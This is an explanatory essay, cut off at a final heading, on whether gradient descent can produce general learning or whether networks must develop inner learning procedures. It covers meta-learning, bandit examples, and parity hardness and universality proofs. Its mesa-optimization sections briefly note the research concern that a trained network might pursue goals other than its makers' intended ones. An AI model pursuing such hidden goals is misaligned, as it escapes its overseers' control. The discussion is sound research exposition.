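# Can gradient descent alone produce general learning, or must systems develop their own learning procedures?

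## What is gradient descent, and what would it mean for a system to have its own learning procedure?

Gradient descent is the method engineers use to train nearly all of today's AI systems, from image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots. People wrote its rule, which is to measure how wrong the system's output is, find the small change to its internal numbers that would reduce the error fastest, make that change, and repeat. Researchers disagree about whether this rule alone can produce general learning, the ability to pick up almost any new subject or skill as a person can. Some argue that it is too crude, and that a general learner has to run its own learning procedure, one that nobody wrote by hand.

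### What the rule does to a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula laid out in layers. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, use a function, ReLU, that keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In their notation the output of unit i is

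a_i = ReLU(Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i)

where a_j is the output of unit j in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight on the connection from j to i, and b_i is the bias. Their notes follow a textbook from 2015, but the same core ideas, they point out, are present in current frontier models.

The a's are activations, temporary numbers that the network computes for each input. The weights (a term that usually includes the biases) are stored numbers that determine what the network computes. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) describes the weights as an implicit store of what the network acquired in training, and training as essentially a repeated update of their values. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a language model has the same weights after answering a million questions as it had before.

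Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network is. The update is then

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss they produce. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

One of the smallest possible networks has a single unit with two weights and no bias. Suppose it predicts how many minutes a courier's trip takes from the distance in kilometres and the number of stops, and both weights start at 1. For a trip of 2 kilometres with 1 stop that took 5 minutes, the network predicts 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. With squared error as the loss, L = (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, so it is −8 for distance and −4 for stops. If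 the learning rate η is 0.05, the distance weight rises to 1.4 and the stops weight to 1.2. The prediction becomes 4 minutes and the loss falls to 1. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 minutes and lowers the loss to 0.25. If η were 0.3 instead, the first step would overshoot to a prediction of 9 minutes and a loss of 16.

The formula also set how much each weight changed. The distance weight moved twice as far as the stops weight because its input was twice as large. Nothing in this arithmetic is specific to couriers or roads, and it works on any network whose loss has a slope. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The smaller versions in the same paper trained with learning rates from 0.0006 down to 0.0001, so each step was tiny. Engineers add refinements, such as estimating the gradient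 from a random batch of data, but the principle is the same as in the courier calculation.

### A learner inside the learner

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting how objects move on different planets. The laws of motion are the same on every planet, but gravity varies. Training a new network for each planet would mean relearning what the planets have in common.

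Suppose engineers train one network on thousands of imaginary planets. For each planet, the network receives a short list of drops, each with a height and a fall time, and must predict the fall time for another height. Gradient descent adjusts the weights during training. The engineers then freeze the weights and test the network on a planet that was not in the training set.

With no drops on the list, the best available guess is something like the average planet. Then we add one drop, a fall of 20 metres that took 4 seconds instead of the roughly 2 it would take on Earth. If training went well, the network will now predict about 2 seconds for a fall of 5 metres, which would take about 1 second on Earth. If the measurements are noisy, more drops will sharpen the estimate. The weights don't change during any of this, so what the network has learned about this planet exists only in its activations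 and is lost when the list is cleared.

Gradient descent is the outer learner in this example, the process that trains the system. The inner learner is whatever procedure the frozen network uses to turn a list of drops into a better prediction. Nobody wrote that procedure. Evolution can also be the outer learner, with genomes in place of weights and an animal's learning during its lifetime as the inner learner. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that an inner procedure may have a different learning rate and way of updating from the outer one, as well as built-in biases that the outer one lacks. In the planet example, the outer learner needs thousands of planets, while the inner one needs a drop or two.

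Meta-learning is training of this sort, on many tasks, so that what the system learns is a way of learning new tasks. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss on one body of data. Meta-learning looks for weights that make the following small:

the average, over tasks T, of L(y, f_w(x, D_T))

D_T is the set of examples from task T (the drops), x is the new question, y is the right answer, and f_w is the network with weights w. No single table of heights and times fits every planet, so the steps that lower this average tend to lead to weights that use D_T. A network that uses D_T well is an inner learner.

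Gradient descent can build a system that has its own learning procedure, so the two options are not mutually exclusive. Gradient descent alone would then have produced the learner, in the sense that no other process changed the weights. But when the system learned in a new setting, such as another planet, its learning would follow different rules from gradient descent, possibly very different ones. Whether this happens in practice, and under what conditions, is a question for theory and for experiments on networks with frozen weights.

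In language models, the inner part is called in-context learning, which means that the model improves at a task by using examples in its input while its weights stay unchanged. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples into the input, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an untranslated sentence. They trained the model on ordinary text rather than on a set of separate small tasks. A passage of ordinary text sometimes repeats the same sub-task, and they suggest that a model learning to predict such text develops skills it can later apply to a new prompt.

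### What counts as a system's own procedure

The planet network learns in its activations, and its learning procedure isn't written down anywhere. Researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or by examining its internal workings.

People also use the phrase for an explicit update rule found by an automated search rather than written by a person. The weights still change during learning, as they do under gradient descent. In the learned optimizers that Mittal and colleagues discuss, a second trained network takes in gradients and outputs changes to the weights. In the courier example, its output would replace "minus 0.05 times the gradient". Mittal and colleagues contrast learned optimizers with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which keeps the human-written gradient rule and learns only a good set of starting weights, from which a few steps are enough for a new task. MAML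 and learned optimizers both store what they learn about the new task in weights, whereas in-context learning leaves it in the input.

An AI system could also write new training code. Like machine-learning researchers today, it would propose a different loss or update formula as ordinary program text, run it, and keep what works. People could read the resulting code, which might well be another version of gradient descent. The procedure would still be the system's own because the system wrote it, even if the learning took place in a successor.

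A fourth term, mesa-optimizer, often gets mixed up with these. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced it out of concern that a trained network might pursue a goal other than the one its makers trained it on. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" for below, as opposed to "meta" for above). Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, so it cannot be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person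 who designed it did the searching.

An inner learner doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer. The planet network might use a formula. Gravity is 2h/t² for a fall from height h in time t, so a fall of 20 metres in 4 seconds gives 2.5 metres per second squared. The network could calculate this for each drop, average the results, and apply the average to the next height. It would then be learning from data without searching through or ranking options. Another network might try a hundred values for gravity, score each against the drops, and keep the best, which would make it a mesa-optimizer as well. The two networks' predictions could agree to several decimal places. A mesa-optimizer also doesn't have to learn, since a network could search by comparing possible routes from scratch on every trip and retain nothing. *From Frege to chatGPT* uses "mesa-optimization" more loosely, for any inner loop,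 and a reader who applies that meaning to Hubinger and colleagues' work could mistake evidence of in-context learning for evidence of internal search.

### Finding the task and learning it

A sceptic can reply that the frozen network learned very little on its new planet, because its weights already encoded the physics and it only had to identify which planet it was on.

In a 2020 forum debate about a network trained on slot-machine problems, each with a different best lever, the commenter Vaniver distinguished task location from task learning. Task location is working out which already known task one faces, while task learning is acquiring a new capability. Vaniver considered the slot-machine network definitely a case of task location, and thought GPT-3 seemed mostly to be one. The planet with gravity of 2.5 is also a case of task location. If that planet had also had a thick atmosphere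 that slowed falling objects, and no training planet had any air, a frozen network that worked out the new law from the drops would have done some task learning.

Vaniver granted that the border is not sharp. A network may cope with a situation it never trained on because the situation lies between two it did train on, or because an abstraction it already learned happens to apply. People may also relabel every success as location once they understand it, much as they have stopped calling things artificial intelligence once machines could do them. Brown and colleagues avoided the issue by defining "in-context learning" to cover both a model that learns a new task from scratch and one that recognises a pattern from training.

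Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) made the distinction testable in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition, their term for something close to Vaniver's location, uses the inputs and labels in a prompt but not how they are paired. Given some film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", a model can guess that the task is to judge sentiment even if the labels are scrambled. So they give models some prompts with random labels, where only recognition can help. In other prompts they replace the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and reassign them for every prompt, so that a model has to use the pairings. They count success there as task learning, but they concede that it might be a more advanced form of recognition, in which a model maps the symbols back onto concepts from training. For example, a model that sorts reviews into 0 and 1 might be treating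 the numbers as labels for negative and positive sentiment.

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds a middle case between selecting a known routine and inferring a new rule, which is combining familiar rules. A robot that sorts objects into bins might, for example, combine a rule about colour with a rule about order. The scheme measures novelty against a controlled training history, which is hard to supply for a model trained on much of the web. Brown and colleagues had to build tools to find test material that was also in GPT-3's training text.

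Much of the dispute over gradient descent is about whether a network with frozen weights can learn new tasks or can only locate tasks it learned in training. If it can only locate them, it can't learn anything beyond what gradient descent already taught it, and more general learning would require something else.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that the human-written gradient rule is enough as long as it never stops running. On this view, the problem is that the weights are frozen after training. A system that kept training while in use should manage continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge and skills throughout its working life without losing the old ones. It should also get well beyond its original training without a new kind of rule. This view becomes less plausible if, whatever engineers try, new updates keep erasing old skills or each new subject takes far more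 examples than a person would need.

Others expect gradient descent to produce a network that does the general learning itself. If so, a network with frozen weights should still be able to learn new tasks, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. A steep fall in performance just outside the range of training tasks would count against this view. So would a failure to build on earlier learning over long periods, because what a network learns in its activations is lost when the input is gone, unless something else stores it.

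The remaining possibility is that better learning rules have to come from another kind of search, such as an evolutionary search over update formulas, or from AI systems that do the research themselves. If so, those rules should beat gradient descent on problems that weren't used to find them, and by more than careful human tuning would achieve. If AI systems write the rules, each improvement should also make the next one easier to find. If the new rules win only on the problems used in the search, or amount to gradient descent with better settings, that would be a reason to keep the human-written rule.

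More than one of these can be true at once. For example, gradient descent might run throughout a system's life, using a formula that an AI system wrote, on a network whose inner learner handles the fast part of the learning.

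## Why might gradient descent be too blunt to produce general learning directly?

The argument that a general learner needs a learning procedure of its own begins with three steps:

1. A general learner meets a great many situations, most of them new to it, and they call for different behaviour.
2. Gradient descent cannot store a good response to every one of them in the weights, because it changes the weights only a little at a time and only after the network has produced an output.
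3. So a general learner has to work out many of its responses while it runs, and for that it needs a learning procedure inside the network.

People take this argument in two directions. One reading (4a) is that gradient descent will itself produce a learning procedure inside the network, because training on enough hard and varied tasks favours networks that can learn. The other (4b) is that gradient descent on an ordinary task will never find a learning procedure, so people would have to set up training that rewards learning directly, as meta-learning does, or look for the procedure with some other kind of search.

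The two readings conflict, though they are easy to confuse. Reading 4a requires gradient descent to be too weak to write all the skills into the weights but strong enough to find a learner, which seems harder. A search too weak to find a learner can't be relied on to install one. So 4a works only if a learner is easier to reach than the skills it replaces. That could be true, since the method of long division takes up less room than a table of every possible answer, but a short method may still be hard to find.

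### When it pays to do the work at run time

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of a 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training would tend to produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches internally for good options. They start from how much selection a good result requires, measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 20 bits are enough to pick one option out of about a million. The outer learner can do this selection during training, or the network can do it at run time for the particular case it is handling.

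Selection during training has to cover every case the network might meet. In the paper's toy model there are N cases, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and the selection available for each one is

(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total selection the outer learner can do, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The network itself does x bits of selection on each case, and f(x) is how much selection the outer learner must do to build a network capable of that.

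Suppose P is 1,000,000 bits, and building an inner optimizer, a network that can do 20 bits of its own selection, uses 400,000 of them. With 10 cases, training alone supplies 100,000 bits per case, and building the inner optimizer would cut this to 60,020. With a million cases, training alone supplies 1 bit per case, and the inner optimizer raises this to 20.6. The two options are equal at 20,000 cases, and the inner optimizer is better above that number. The paper's own example is evolution, which gave plants simple fixed responses but gave some animals brains that find new ones.

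The toy model assumes that the outer learner will settle on whichever x gives the best total. Reading 4b denies this, so the model gives no reason to reject 4b. The model also concerns search, which need not involve learning. Still, part of its reasoning applies to inner learners. As the number of cases grows, work done on the case at hand becomes more useful relative to work spread across all of them.

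The paper also argues from compression. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, partly because a network has limited capacity. For a long and complicated maze, the full list of turns may be longer than a general procedure for solving any maze. An outer learner biased strongly enough towards short solutions might therefore produce the general procedure even if it had trained only on that one maze. This is the more useful argument for 4a because, if it holds, an ordinary task could produce a general method without a meta-learning setup.

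The network's design also affects whether an inner optimizer forms. A system that stores the right output for each input separately, as in a table, can never be an optimizer. A system that carries information from step to step is more likely to develop an inner optimizer, because it has more time to complete a long computation. These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which inner optimizers arise were "very poorly understood". They expected inner optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

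David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gave a much shorter argument in a 2020 forum comment about future versions of GPT. He suggested that learning algorithms will produce inner optimizers to the extent that the algorithms are weak and their tasks are hard. If a future model mastered human language, and doing so without something like planning was too hard, people should assume that planning was happening inside the model. Krueger was very unsure how much weight this argument deserved.

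Krueger's argument concerns what must be true if gradient descent succeeds. If a student passes an exam that was far too long to memorise, the student must have worked out some of the answers, but it doesn't follow that the next student will pass. Similarly, a weak algorithm may simply fail at a hard task. The argument supports step 3, that a general learner would have to do some learning of its own, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will ever produce one.

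### Learning that can't wait for an update

Evan Hubinger made a different case in a 2020 forum exchange with Vladimir Mikulik, his co-author on the paper (listed on the forum under *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). They were discussing reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to earn more. It can adjust them only after it has acted and received the reward. Hubinger argued that if the system needs to learn something in order to act well, the network has to do that learning itself.

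He also gave a more formal version. A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. Let π* be the best policy, and suppose every reasonably fast program that comes close to π* has to run some operation f. Then a trained policy that performs about as well must run f too. Gradient descent can't run f for the policy, because it would have to apply f to the current observation and put the result into the weights before the policy acted.

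A slot-machine game, or bandit problem, shows how much this can matter. One of the machine's two arms pays 1 on every pull, and the other pays nothing. A coin toss before each game decides which arm pays, and the player then has 10 pulls.

A policy that has no memory and whose weights change only between games pulls the left arm with some probability p. Whatever p is, its chance of pulling the paying arm is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, so it earns 5 rewards per game on average. Even a million games of training won't raise that average, because each update shifts p in favour of the arm that paid in the last game, while a new coin toss picks the paying arm for the next one.

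A policy that remembers the result of its first pull can earn 9.5 rewards on average, which is the most any policy can average. The first pull is still a guess and earns 0.5 on average, but it reveals which arm gives rewards, so the policy can collect all nine of the remaining ones. The policy's weights don't change during the game either, so the extra 4.5 rewards come entirely from the information it keeps in its activations.

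### Updating after every pull

Mikulik replied that in reinforcement learning, an engineer can update the weights after every observation instead of waiting until the end of the game. The policy then needs no other memory, because its weights already reflect the result of the first pull when it makes the second.

How well this works depends on the update rule. Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and pulls left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ is 0. A common rule, the policy gradient, changes θ after each pull by

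η × (reward − 0.5) × s

where η is the learning rate and s is 1 − p after a left pull and −p after a right pull. Starting from 0, the first pull moves θ by a quarter of η, always in favour of the paying arm. If η is 0.1, the chance of pulling the paying arm goes from 50 per cent to 50.6 per cent, and the policy expects about 5.3 rewards per game. If η is 40, the chance jumps to 99.995 per cent and the policy expects almost exactly 9.5.

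The second figure holds only if someone resets θ to 0 before each game. Otherwise the policy starts the next game almost certain to pull the old arm. If that arm no longer gives rewards, ten failures in a row hardly move θ because s is so close to zero. The average falls back to about 5.

So the objection refutes step 2's claim that gradient descent always learns too late. Gradient descent can do all the learning in this game if it runs after every pull and the update rule suits the game. Other human-written rules would need less extreme settings. For example, a rule that estimated each arm's payout and always pulled the better arm could reach 9.5 with a moderate learning rate. But a person who knows the game has to choose such a rule, whereas a network trained on many games could acquire a suitable one from experience.

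Mikulik thought that gradient updates aren't a very effective way to keep track of information within a game. Playing more complicated bandits well requires a running summary of what each arm has paid. A policy without memory can keep that summary only in its weights, and small steps may be a poor way to move from weights that represent one summary to weights that represent another. A network with memory can keep the summary in its activations, which can change in any way. Mikulik guessed that MAML, the method that learns good starting weights, would arrange the weights so that small steps did work. He also suspected that a network with memory, trained on many bandits, would learn to learn even if its weights changed after every observation. If so, the timing of updates is not the main reason that inner learners arise.

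Mikulik accepted that no update can use a reward that hasn't arrived, but he couldn't see what learning could take place within a single step. He reasoned that any lasting change would show up only at the next step, and by then gradient descent could have made the change itself. Hubinger replied with the example of language modelling, where a model has to work out from the prompt what a person is trying to do in order to predict what they will write next. Mikulik called this a good point and added that learning in this everyday sense might not require a reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the model.

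Even in that case, gradient descent could be used. A prompt is text, so an engineer could have the model predict each word of it and update the weights after every word, before asking for the continuation. The timing argument therefore shows only that if the weights stay fixed while a system takes in new information, as they do in ordinary use of a language model, any learning has to happen in the activations. It doesn't prove that a general learner must have an inner learner.

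### Reacting and learning

Mikulik also wanted the participants to use the word "learning" less freely. He credited Rohin Shah, another participant, with the point that some tasks need a policy that acts differently depending on what it observes. Such responses can become very sophisticated without resembling how a reinforcement-learning system learns.

For example, the whole procedure of the policy with an expected 9.5 rewards is to pull the same arm again if it gave a reward and switch if it didn't, which is about as complicated as a thermostat. The objection is to step 3, the inference that a system must contain a learning procedure because it must respond to what it observes.

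Step 3 looks stronger when the game is harder. Suppose each arm has its own fixed, unknown probability of giving a reward, so one result reveals little about an arm. Each pull then has four possible outcomes, because the arm can be left or right and the pull can be rewarded or not. Over 10 pulls, a policy may have to act on any of 349,525 histories, including the empty one at the start. A table could still list a response to each, but for 100 pulls it would need more than 10^59 entries. Yet four running totals, the rewarded and unrewarded pulls on each arm, contain everything in the history that matters for the next pull.

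A network that plays the long game well must be keeping something like those totals, since it can't be using the table. It must also update them as results come in and change its behaviour accordingly, and it would be odd not to call that learning. But the network has only shown that it can learn about slot machines, and step 3 needs a procedure that also works for learning French.

### The cost of searching

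Another objection is that inner search uses up computing time. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) accepts that a search procedure can be a very short program, but disputes that gradient descent looks for short programs. Human programmers do, because their time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a calculation of fixed size. The post's example has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A procedure that tries out candidates must fit within those limits, and it uses computation that could have gone into better direct responses. The post suggests that the outcome might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

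In the comments, the post's author gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The author thought that it plays at a very high level and very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move, but people wrote that search into the program.

Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They expected that a penalty on running time would push the outer learner to work out heuristics in advance. They observed that engineers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours doing the work in training. For language models, however, the limit on computation is less strict than it seems, because it applies to a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers makes many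 passes.

Hubinger's post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* contains a possible reply. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that solves it. Hubinger combines many different tasks into one meta-learning task and argues that even the minimal circuit for the combined task has to run a search over models. One objection is that this argument already assumes search is the most efficient method, which the 2022 post denies for modern tasks and networks.

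John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose earlier work the post criticises, objected to its definition of search as evaluating candidates and returning the best. He uses the word for any method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. He wrote that trying one action after another is a wildly inefficient way to do that, and that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The post's author replied that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method that solves a set of equations by direct calculation, without comparing candidates. Much of their disagreement is about what "search" means, but under either definition, a network with limited resources will not do much brute-force trial and error.

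The objection about computation applies to 4a, the claim that training will favour an inner learner, but it covers only some inner learners. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. It also accepts that gradient descent may favour inner procedures that steer towards a target without comparing options. Many learning procedures also need little computation. The four running totals in the slot-machine game need one addition per pull, so a limit on computation is no reason to expect gradient descent to avoid them.

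### Whether small steps can reach a learner

The conflict between 4a and 4b remains unsettled because it depends on what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can reach an inner optimizer only by a path that improves performance at nearly every step. Optimization algorithms are complicated, and a large part of one may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. If so, nothing leads gradient descent towards it.

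The coin-toss game has a path of this kind. Suppose a network has an unreliable memory, so that on every pull after the first it chooses the paying arm with probability q. Its expected total is 0.5 + 9q rewards, which is 5 when q is 0.5, 5.9 when q is 0.6 and 9.5 when q is 1. Each small improvement in memory raises the expected total, so gradient descent has a slope to follow from the beginning.

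If the same arm gave the reward in every game, that slope would soon disappear. Gradient descent could set the weights to pull that arm every time, for 10 rewards out of 10, and memory would add nothing. 4b is right about this case, because a task with a fixed answer creates no pressure for gradient descent to build a learner. The coin toss before each game makes this a meta-learning problem.

But ordinary data can contain something like the coin toss. Text from the web changes subject, author and style from one document to the next, so a model that predicts it has to infer these anew each time. This can happen without anyone designing a meta-learning setup, and Brown and colleagues suggested much the same about GPT-3. On data like that, 4a and 4b make nearly the same prediction.

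Other procedures may have no gradual path. A maze-solving procedure that fails to record which corridors it has already tried can go round in circles, and may do no better than turning at random. The parts that work then don't improve the results until the missing part is added. Hubinger and colleagues thought that much would depend on how well training can get past such gaps. It isn't obvious whether the path to a procedure general enough to learn both French and slot machines is more like the coin-toss game or the maze. Mathematicians have proved that the slope is almost flat for some simpler problems.

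## What can gradient descent provably find, and what does it miss?

The parity problem is the standard example of a task with almost no slope to follow. Each input is a string of bits, and someone has secretly picked some of the positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones at those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. If the secret positions are 1 and 3, the string 1011 gets +1, because those positions hold two ones, an even number. The learner receives labelled strings and must predict the labels of new strings.

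A nearly correct guess does no better than chance here. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, and a learner has found 1 and 3. Its predictions are right only when bit 4 is zero, which is half the time. If the label were instead the majority vote of the same three bits, bit 1 alone would match it 75 per cent of the time. A network that put some weight on bit 1 would then beat chance, and gradient descent could improve it from there.

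In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, more than enough to compute any parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

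### How little the gradient depends on the answer

Their explanation starts from how much the gradient would change if the secret were different. Write h for the target, p_w(x) for the network's output on input x, and E for the average over all inputs. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

E[p_w(x) ∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p_w(x)]

Only the second term involves the target. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the derivative of the output with respect to each weight.

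Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is zero. Functions like this are called orthogonal, and they behave like perpendicular axes. An arrow of length G can't point strongly along a billion perpendicular axes at once, because the squares of its components add up to at most G². The average squared component is therefore at most G² divided by the number of axes. The same reasoning applied to the network's derivatives gives the theorem

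Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

H is the family of possible targets, |H| is the number of targets, and F is the loss. The left side is the average squared distance between the gradient for a randomly chosen target and the average gradient over all targets. G(w)² bounds the mean squared size of ∇p_w.

For 30 bits there are 2^30 possible secrets, or about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret (the signal) is typically no bigger than G/√(2^30), or G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from a random batch of b examples adds sampling noise of roughly G/√b. To shrink the noise to the size of the signal, the batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are different 30-bit strings. At 60 bits the signal is about a billionth of G, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

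The bound holds for any architecture and at any fixed setting of the weights, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't avoid it. Training fails because the loss surface is nearly flat and slopes in nearly the same direction whatever the secret is, not because training gets stuck in a bad local minimum, as people often suppose when a network fails to learn.

A gradient is blunt in the sense that it describes the loss only near the current weights, and only as an average over examples. If no nearby network correlates noticeably with the target function, the gradient contains almost no information about which function is the target.

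A small variance doesn't by itself prove that training fails, because exact arithmetic could still detect a tiny signal. The proofs therefore also assume that each gradient has a small error. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that the argument works only for certain worst-case errors, chosen to hide the signal. The choice of target also matters, because engineers who know in advance that the label is the parity of all the bits can pick a network that learns it.

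### What averaging throws away

Parity is easy for Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving sets of equations, because each example is an equation. Suppose the strings 110 and 100 are both labeled odd. They differ only in the second position and have the same label, so the second position is not part of the secret. The first position must be, because the string 100 is labeled odd and has a 1 only there. The number of examples the method needs grows in proportion to the number of bits d, and the number of operations in proportion to d³, which is 27,000 for 30 bits.

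Elimination works by comparing examples with one another, and averaging destroys the information needed for that comparison. Learning theorists study this limit through statistical queries. Each query gives the learner the average of a chosen quantity over the data, such as how often bit 1 matches the label, correct to within a tolerance τ. The learner has no access to individual examples. Each component of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a statistical-query method and has the same limits.

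Because parities act like perpendicular axes, we can also estimate how many queries it would take to learn one. For any one query, fewer than 1/τ² of the possible targets can shift the answer by more than the tolerance, τ. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is at most 10,000. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 parities on 100 bits, so a learner would need around 10^26 queries to have a good chance of detecting any sign of the target. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so it would need around 10^20 steps.

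Some failures of gradient descent are much easier to repair. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also studied a target whose output is rounded down to one of a fixed set of levels. If the network rounds in the same way, a small change in its weights usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A different update rule, also written by people and also local, solved the problem efficiently. A better update rule can therefore fix this failure, whereas any rule that works only from approximate averages fails on parity.

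### Networks built to learn anything

In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. With a batch of one, nothing is averaged. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if any algorithm can efficiently learn a family of targets from examples, this single-example version can learn it about as well, given a suitable network and starting weights. This includes parity. "Efficiently" means that the time and the number of examples grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The starting weights don't depend on which target in the family is the right one, and the result still holds with a moderate amount of noise.

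The same paper has a negative result for large batches, whatever the starting weights. If m is the batch size and σ the amount of noise in each step, the chance of a wrong prediction is at least

½ − (JF/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the family. For 30-bit parities it is about one in a billion. JF is the sum of the gradient sizes when the same network trains on random labels. When m is very large, the last bracket is tiny and the network can barely do better than chance, but when m is 1, the bracket is at least 1 and the formula no longer limits the network's accuracy.

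*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the boundary between the two results depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, the size of the rounding error in each gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any method that learns from examples. One example in a batch of 64 changes the average of a yes-or-no quantity by 1/64, so a learner with fine enough rounding can recover the exact count. It can then count how many strings in the batch begin with 1, how many of those continue with 0, and so on, until only one string matches. The learner can read the rest of that string's bits from the averages and use the string as an individual example for elimination.

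If bρ² is large, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner. At a precision of 1/100, batches of up to 12 examples are small enough for full power. Batches are too large once they exceed 10,000 times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the network and the length of training. Nobody knows what happens for sizes in between. Even training on the whole dataset at every step can be universal, provided the precision is finer than 1/8 divided by the number of examples. For a million examples, that takes 23 bits.

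It may seem odd that a rule as simple as gradient descent can imitate every other learner. The construction is easiest to follow for a single step. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and the network's output is

1 − wΦ(x)

where Φ(x) is something the imitated algorithm needs to measure and w starts at 0. The network then outputs 1 for every input, so it is wrong only on examples labelled 0. One step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labelled 1 counting as zero. The step has written a measurement into a weight. Other parts of the network read that weight, work out what to measure next, and arrange for the next step to write the result into a fresh one.

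So the learning procedure is in the starting weights, and it uses gradient descent to write to memory. For a network to perform elimination, someone has to know about elimination and build it in. Abbe and colleagues write that their network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They add that no single network could learn everything that is learnable, unless standard assumptions in cryptography are wrong.

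Universality is weak support for the view that the human-written gradient rule is enough, though people sometimes cite it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable starting network exists for each learnable family, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find one. If anything, the constructed network is an example of a system with its own learning procedure, one that stores what it learns in weights rather than activations.

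### Starting from ordinary random weights

Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random, in a way that treats all the inputs alike. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, analyzed how this symmetry limits what a network can learn. Suppose someone flips the sign of the third input throughout the data. The random weights attached to that input were as likely to be negative as positive, so training will on average go exactly as before. The starting weights therefore contain no information about which sign-flipped version of a function is the right one, and a network that can learn one version from them can learn every other version too.

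For example, let every input be +1 or −1, and let the target be the sum of the inputs, counted in cycles of eight (so 8 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1). With seven inputs at +1 and three at −1, the answer is 4. The rule is simple, but an ordinary fully connected network that could learn it from noisy labels could equally well learn it with a secret sign attached to each input. That would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so unless they are wrong, stochastic gradient descent from this starting point can't learn the rule in a reasonable time. This result requires no assumption about errors in the gradient, and it applies even when each batch is a single example.

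Abbe and Boix-Adserà also characterised what fully connected networks can learn by gradient descent with noise when the inputs are random bit strings. A network can do noticeably better than always outputting zero only if the target correlates with the parity of just a few bits, or of nearly all of them. Using more than two layers doesn't help with this.

Learning the target fully requires more. With inputs of +1 and −1, the parity of three bits is the product x₁x₂x₃, which has no simpler term for a network to learn first. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but is much easier to learn, because a network can find x₁ on its own, which helps it find x₁x₂ and then the full product. Theorists call this structure a staircase. Earlier work gave evidence that efficient learning requires a staircase or something like it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà extended that evidence to a wider range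 of networks, for targets that depend on only a few of the inputs.

### Supplying the missing steps

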